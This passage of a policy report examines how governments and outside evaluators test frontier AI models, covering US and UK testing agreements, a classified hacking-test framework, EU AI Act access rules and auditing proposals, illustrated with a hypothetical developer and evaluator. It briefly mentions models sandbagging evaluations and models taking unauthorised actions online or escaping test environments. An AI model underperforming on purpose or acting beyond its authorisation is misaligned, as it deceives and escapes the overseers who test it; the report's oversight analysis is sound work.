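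These accounts are good evidence that government testers find real faults, but weaker evidence that they need classified information to do so. A private security firm with the same access might well have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The developers also chose what to publish, and a company is more likely to describe a flaw it has fixed than one it hasn't.

### The terms, as far as they are public

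CAISI's agreements with AI companies date from 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*, both companies signed memoranda giving the institute access to new models before and after release. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, its parent agency, said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan.

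The table compares what the two institutes have said about their terms. AISI's entries come mostly from an account it wrote before it changed its name in February 2025, so its practice may be different now.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Leading developers, voluntarily | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Access | Seeks versions with and without safeguards, and fine-tuning | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
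| Confidentiality | Government rules for commercially sensitive information, plus code names and named access lists | Not stated in the May announcement |
| Clearances | Not stated in AISI's account | Not stated, but the agreements allow classified testing |
| Use of results | Feedback to developers; advice to government | Voluntary product improvements; informing government about AI abilities and international competition |

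AISI divides its staff into groups and gives each group only the information its role requires. CAISI's arrangement may spread information more widely. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. This brings in expertise that CAISI lacks, but a developer that thinks it is dealing with one small office may be showing its model to several agencies. Calder should ask for a list of those agencies.

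AISI said it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that bear on national security. If a tester discovers that Calder's model can carry out a secret method of attack, explaining the problem to Calder might reveal the method. The tester could therefore end up warning Calder that the model is dangerous without giving enough detail to fix it. A few cleared employees at Calder would help, although they couldn't freely explain the problem to their colleagues.

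### What a government adds to the risk

A government office that tests the strongest models from five companies is an attractive target for spies. Intelligence agencies are better defended than a nonprofit, but they have lost dangerous tools before. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Hackers then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

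A model kept away from government could still be stolen. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies couldn't stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If testers work on the developer's servers, government testing adds little risk to the weights, but it gives more people logins and creates a store of findings about what each model can do and how to get round its safeguards.

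An agency may also want to use the model it is testing. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. If the model finds a flaw during a test, the agency could keep it secret for its own operations instead of telling the software's maker. A private evaluator could do the same, but that would go against its stated purpose, whereas an intelligence agency might regard the flaw as a legitimate gain. The agreement therefore needs to specify what testers may do with anything the model discovers.

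Political control is a separate danger. A minister can replace a tester's director, stop its reports or decide which allies may see a model. All three reportedly happened in the United States in 2026.

### An order for voluntary tests

In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer says people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

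The May agreements seemed to give CAISI a larger role. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for an administration that had put speed before safeguards. Officials were already considering going further, and some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to a New York Times report relayed in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation.

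President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
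3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but leaves the details to the framework. It also says that this part does not authorise a compulsory licensing scheme. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

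Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but emphasises how much official machinery it creates. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, a claim that overlooks CAISI's work. The order gives CAISI little prominence. It makes the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA responsible for the framework, and gives NIST only a consultative role. The order's classified tests cover hacking, so they wouldn't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

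#### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. Some officials reportedly felt that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

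The halt drew criticism from the president's own party. In the *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), released on 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, to allow publication where possible. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Budd's complaint is harder to dismiss as partisan, and it shows that even people who mainly want America to beat China lose something when CAISI stops publishing.

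#### A finished framework that nobody can read

The agencies met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the framework was complete and that officials were discussing next steps. Officials told AI companies at a meeting that month that they planned to review only closed models, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

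That exclusion makes practical sense because the government can download an open model after release without asking anyone. But testing before release matters more for security, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are public.

The framework remained unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued federal agencies, complaining that they had revealed very little about how they test models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

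Secrecy about the framework makes it hard to judge how secure the tests are. The public can't tell whether the NSA may use a submitted model for its own operations, how many people may see it, or when the government must delete what it has kept. Participating developers presumably know more, but companies deciding whether to join and allies deciding whether to rely on the results may not.

### Who sees an American model first?

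On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

An administration official said that the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official's reported explanation didn't mention AISI's accident in July, when models took unauthorised actions on the open internet, though it could have been another argument for the policy.

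The request helps explain why AISI got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release that month. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to include more partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

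A government has a reasonable case for seeing a model before foreign governments do. If the model can find thousands of unknown flaws, early access lets the government repair its own systems before anyone steals the model or leaks the flaws it found. Until those repairs are done, each foreign government office with access adds people who could cause a leak.

But testing in sequence takes longer. Suppose Calder has a nearly finished model five weeks before launch. If American officials use their full 30 days before anyone else starts, AISI gets five days, although it says its standard tests take one to two weeks. Calder must then delay the launch or accept a less thorough British test. The two governments could instead test at the same time on Calder's servers, where British testers would never hold the weights. The American government could even have Calder limit British testers to safeguard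 tests until America had patched its systems. That would address most of the stated worry while still using AISI's skill at finding weaknesses in filters.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At the $250,000 per employee assumed earlier, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people, and AISI's for about 320. The NSA has far greater resources, but the order directs its tests at hacking. A rule that made AISI wait until last would therefore delay one of the better-funded testers in areas other than hacking.

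#### The request is withdrawn

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, developers could again share unreleased models with AISI without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment. Butcher adds that the change also covers Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

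Butcher also writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico and Reuters described a request. A company can legally turn down a request, but Britain reportedly recovered its access by lobbying Washington, which suggests that both governments treated the decision as the White House's rather than the companies'. The reversal was good news for AISI, but it is hard to plan tests around access that officials can withdraw in September and restore in October. A published agreement between the two governments, with a fixed limit on how long American testers can have exclusive access to a model, would protect AISI better.

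### Closer to the White House

The day after the reversal, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the centre, so their influence probably began before the June order.

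In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre still wasn't publishing its research, five months after the pause began in June.

Supporters argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre, which has a budget of only $10 million, more attention and money. A tester whose warnings reach senior officials quickly may also influence a launch that a distant office in the Commerce Department would be too late to affect. Critics fear that officials could change or soften findings to suit AI companies or the president. The Associated Press story doesn't report a case of this, but the lack of public reports makes it hard for outsiders to find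 one. Publishing even short summaries, with the date the technical staff finished their work, would make interference easier to spot.

### Should the tests be classified?

Some tests are possible only in secret, because no responsible tester could publish questions based on nuclear weapon designs or the weak points of real power stations. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data. If testers published a threshold for hacking ability, a developer could aim to stay just below it, perhaps by having its model underperform on the relevant tasks.

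But classification also hides mistakes. Suppose a secret test has 200 hacking tasks, and a model is covered, and so gets extra scrutiny, if it completes at least half of them. If a fault makes 20 tasks impossible, a model that can do 54 per cent of the other 180 completes about 97, which is below the 100 needed, and escapes the scrutiny. These figures are invented, but faulty tasks are a familiar problem. Outsiders know about the faulty prompt in AISI's July test because AISI published a report. If the NSA made the same mistake, only people with clearances could find it, and they might be the people who wrote the test.

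The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. The centres would assess the tests, while cleared officials would keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order doesn't define.

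Having the research centres check the tests looks like the most practical remedy, because it adds experts without making the questions public. The centres rely on defence contracts but not on AI developers for money, so they would be more independent of Calder than of the Pentagon. Checking the tests would use up some of the 30 days unless the centres did it before a model arrived. That would be better anyway, because a faulty test should be repaired before anyone relies on its result.

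The case for classified test questions justifies only some of the secrecy of 2026. The order calls for classified benchmarks but doesn't require the framework around them to be secret. The government could publish the rules on access, use and deletion without revealing any questions. After launch, it could also publish which models it had tested, for how many days, and whether the developer had changed anything as a result. CAISI's past reports show that the government can describe a model's abilities in public, at least when the model is already on sale.

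Developers have an interest in this openness too. If a secret test wrongly finds that Calder's model is dangerous, Calder may lose weeks of sales without learning why. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but doesn't give Calder a right to see them. A right of appeal to a cleared reviewer who hadn't worked on the test would protect both the company and the test's credibility.

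### What can a developer refuse?

A developer can legally refuse the tests. Neither institute has powers like those of the European Union's AI Office, and the June order expressly creates no compulsory licence. Refusing can still lose the developer money if the government asking for the model is also a customer or can restrict who may use the model.

Earlier in 2026 the administration named Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. The dispute concerned military use, not testing, but it showed other developers that they could lose business with the rest of the government if they refused one part of it. Axios reported that the White House was later working on guidance that would let agencies bypass the designation and adopt new Anthropic models. Anthropic evidently had some bargaining power,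 because the government still wanted its models.

In June, the government went beyond purchasing. Sy and Hudgins described the order that led Anthropic to switch off a new model as unprecedented (*Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). Officials also asked OpenAI that month to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff about plans for a limited rollout. By July, Constantin argued that power over early access had passed from the developers to the government (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

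"Deciding" may be too strong, since OpenAI could have agreed to the request because it shared the security concerns, not because it was coerced. But a company that has just watched a competitor switch off a model on government orders will see the next request differently. This table shows how Calder's position would depend on what officials wanted.

| What the government wants | Can Calder refuse? | What happened in a similar case |
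|---|---|---|
| To test a model before release | Yes | Five developers signed agreements with CAISI |
| Calder to keep the model from AISI for now | Yes, if it is only a request | Anthropic appears to have agreed |
| A launch limited to approved partners | Yes, if it is only a request | OpenAI reportedly planned a limited rollout |
| No access for foreign nationals | Not safely, if it is a legal order | Anthropic disabled two models for all customers |
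| Military use for any lawful purpose | Yes, by declining the contract | The government named Anthropic a supply chain risk |

Britain has less leverage over American developers than the US government does, although it is a potential customer. Butcher reports that Britain plans to use frontier AI to protect government departments. Anthropic still withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI when the US government asked it to. A developer that receives conflicting requests from two governments will usually prioritize the request from its own.

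Calder would do better to negotiate the terms of a test than to refuse it. It could offer access on its own servers and require the government to name every participating agency. The agreement could forbid testers to use the model for operations or to pass results to officials negotiating to buy from Calder. It could also require testers to report software flaws to the people who can fix them. Calder might have to accept exceptions for genuine emergencies, but it could ask that a named senior official approve each one.

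Calder should also get every request in writing, with a statement of whether it is legally binding. Companies may treat a phone call from the White House as an order even when the caller has no authority to give one. A written request would let Calder's lawyers verify that authority and would leave a record for Congress or a court to examine later.

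## What laws and industry codes require

Developers can legally refuse to give American and British government testers access to a model, but the European Union can order them to provide it. Few other rules go that far. Most either require a company to describe its outside testing or record the company's promise to arrange some.

| Rule or plan | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
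| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable for these models since 2 August 2026 | Developers must evaluate risky models; the EU may demand access for its own tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies sign voluntarily | Outside evaluators, with "adequate" access |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Companies must disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, taking effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure |
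| Paris Call | Signed by governments and companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| UK assurance roadmap | Government plan | Professional standards for assurance firms |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Four levels of audit |

### The European law and its code

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Those that don't sign must comply some other way. The Commission says most of the developers concerned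 have signed.

A signatory to the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate its model, in addition to its own staff. It can skip this for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. To qualify, the new model can score at most negligibly higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, and nothing else about it can suggest a greater danger. A new flagship will rarely qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might. A weakness of the exemption is that the older model can be one that went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it.

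A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones. It must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. The think tank interface had argued that this should be the only exemption.

In the earlier example, Calder approached Fenwick Lab ten weeks before launch. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing would take eight of those weeks, leaving only two for vetting, the contract and the report.

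#### What each side owes the other

To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. It must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see, and it must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place". The Code doesn't define "appropriate". It mentions RAND's report on protecting weights, but only as guidance for the developer's own security.

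The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The Commission says an evaluator should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence, but it also says its views may change.

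Under the Code, the developer must give a qualified evaluator "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Access can include activations, gradients, output probabilities, raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate". The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. It also covers resources such as enough computing power to repeat a failed run and engineers to fix bugs that lower the model's score.

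The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. This supports Fenwick in its dispute with Calder over logs. It also means Calder needs Fenwick's express permission to monitor a hacking test by reading the transcripts as they appear.

#### Stronger protection after launch

Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its reasoning if available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies here too. Evaluators can work through an API, at the developer's premises or on hardware the developer supplies.

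The European Commission's Code gives these evaluators much of what researchers have wanted from a safe harbour. The developer promises not to retaliate against them legally or technically if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering the public. It can't delay or block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. By comparison, OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no deadline for approving a report.

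The section on evaluations before launch has no equivalent deadline. Developers must include any available outside reports in the Model Report they send to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A strict contract could therefore keep Fenwick's findings out of the Model Report. The Code would protect the public better if the 30-day limit also applied to findings from before launch.

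### When the Commission does the testing

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

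The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access the Commission can request when it evaluates an AI model. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for API access, source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede it.

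The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This protects the tester's questions but leaves the Commission to watch for stolen logins itself.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. Experts must commit to maintaining security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. It must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract isn't an automatic bar, but the Commission has to weigh independence against experience. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular know how to test unreleased models largely because they have worked with developers. An academic group with no such contracts would look more independent but would probably have less practice. The AI Office's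 planned scoring system won't settle how to weigh the two, because the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excludes experts appointed under Article 92 from its scope.

Refusing access can lead to a fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent maximum applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a breach.

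#### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. She didn't name the companies. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request that carries the threat of a fine.

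The AI Office still prefers to start with dialogue, probably partly because its resources are small. Stan (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

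The summer's hacking incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escape a test environment. This is probably because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and some of the models involved were unreleased. Signatories to the voluntary Code have promised to assess risks throughout development, including before release, but that promise is weaker than a legal duty.

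### Is a week of API queries adequate?

Suppose Calder has signed the Code and offers Fenwick five working days of API queries for its hacking test. The Code gives 20 working days as an example, not a minimum, and the time can vary with the risk and the novelty of the method. Five days might be enough for Fenwick to rerun automated tests it has already used on several models, since AISI says such tests take a few days. But five days is too short if Fenwick has to build and debug a new simulated network.

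The version Calder provides also matters. The Code requires evaluations to match the skill of likely attackers and to minimise the risk of underestimating the model. A week with the public version, which refuses most hacking requests, would almost certainly fall short, but the same time with safeguards off and access to the model's raw reasoning could be adequate for a routine test. Fenwick would have a stronger claim to activations if it suspected sandbagging, which the Code specifically directs developers to guard against.

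Recent testing periods look short compared with the Code's example. METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1. This doesn't prove a breach, because a developer might give one evaluator a month and use others for shorter, supplementary tests. Developers must describe in the Model Report the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or the evaluators must tell the AI Office directly. Officials can therefore compare Calder's five days with what its competitors offered, even if the public can't.

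*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still make too many of these judgements out of sight, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It calls for a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For Calder, that would mean stating that it chose five days and why, which seems a modest request.

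### Can a developer refuse on security grounds?

Suppose Fenwick asks for a copy of the weights, and Calder refuses because Fenwick's staff share passwords and keep transcripts on personal laptops. Calder's position is strong, since an evaluator without appropriate security isn't qualified under the Code, and the Code doesn't list a copy of the weights among the access an evaluator may need. Calder must also track every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt them, and run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access.

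Calder's position is much weaker if it uses the same argument to refuse access to activations or fine-tuning on its own servers. Under the European Commission's Code, developers are to consider the security risk of deeper access and "implement appropriate security measures". This most naturally means that Calder should find a safer way to provide the access, such as running Fenwick's analysis itself. If Fenwick can't be trusted even with that, Calder needs another evaluator, and it must search properly before claiming that none is available.

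So security can be a lawful reason to refuse a particular evaluator or kind of access, but it doesn't excuse a signatory from outside testing altogether. Because nobody has defined "appropriate" security, Calder could still abuse the rule by demanding protection against a foreign intelligence service, knowing that no small nonprofit could provide it.

Calder decides first whether Fenwick's security is good enough. The AI Office can question that decision, evaluate the model itself or seek a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine. But the Code gives Fenwick no right of appeal. The AI Office has launched complaint and whistleblower tools, as Mätzler notes, but a complaint is unlikely to get Fenwick access to the model before launch. A quick ruling from someone independent of both sides would be more useful than a fine two years later.

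The same questions are open for embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, asks who should grade these evaluators, how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their reports. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, which would move some of these decisions from the companies to a public body.

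Calder has fewer grounds for refusing the Commission. It can object that an appointed expert lacks independence or expertise, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. But the 2026 regulation has no clause that lets a developer withhold a model because it distrusts the Commission's security. Calder would have to argue that the evaluation didn't need the weights, and its best counter-offer would be access to the model on its own servers.

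### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased model weights. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved.

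The law doesn't require a company to hire an evaluator or give one any particular access. Calder could comply by reporting accurately that Fenwick had a week of API queries, or that nobody outside the company tested the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 is more precise about secrecy. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the full text for five years. Evaluators could usefully copy this rule into their contracts. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

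Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, relying on published frameworks instead of compulsory outside audits. In both states, a refusal on security grounds is therefore left to the contract between the developer and the evaluator.

### Promises and plans

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate", ways to shut models down, and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak. The criticism is fair on testing, because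 Calder could decide under the Call that a week of queries was appropriate without breaking any promise. The EU's Code also uses "as appropriate", but it gives 20 days as an example of a testing period and lists kinds of access testers might get, and there is a regulator that can ask questions.

In the United States, leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. It is easy to verify whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but not what the auditor is allowed to see. A company could meet the deadline by hiring someone who only reads policy documents and has no access to a model.

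Britain's plan covers the checking of AI systems generally, from hiring software to medical tools. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the government promised to bring together experts to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance firms need. It also announced an £11 million innovation fund. The guidance on information could help Fenwick negotiate, because developers often cite security and confidentiality when they withhold material. But the roadmap doesn't oblige developers to hand anything over.

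### Audits with four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with Miles Brundage of AVERI as lead author, would have outside auditors examine whole companies as well as individual models. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover models that the company uses only internally, which a test of a public product would miss.

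The proposal grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in them. A higher grade requires more access because the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Access needed | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on the company's information | Roughly the best that outsiders got in early 2026 | Yes; the suggested baseline |
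| 2 | More about risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information, such as governance records and staff interviews | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Risks across the full range of relevant systems and processes, with few untested assumptions | Broad access to those systems and processes | No |
| 4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Evidence that the company couldn't have faked | No |

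The access entries for the top two levels are partly inferred from what the auditor would need to establish. At Level 4, for example, Fenwick would need a way to confirm that Calder's training records were complete and that no hidden model existed, perhaps with evidence from the chips. The embedded programmes that began in late 2026 look like a step towards Level 2.

The assurance levels would make a week of API queries easier to judge. A developer could still offer Fenwick that access, but Fenwick would have to publish its report with a low assurance level, so readers would know not to treat the report as a check on the whole company. Findings would also lapse automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model.

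*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests varying auditors' access to sensitive information. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's office under a stricter non-disclosure agreement, and an AI system could summarise material that no outsider may read. The first method is common in other industries. The second is riskier, since an auditor who reads only a summary has to trust that the AI included details unfavourable to the developer.

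The proposal would also create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. The nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also decide whether Fenwick's security was good enough for a given level of access, so Calder would no longer judge its own examiner. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work from compulsory audits. This is a reason to make the overseer independent of the evaluators as well as the developers.
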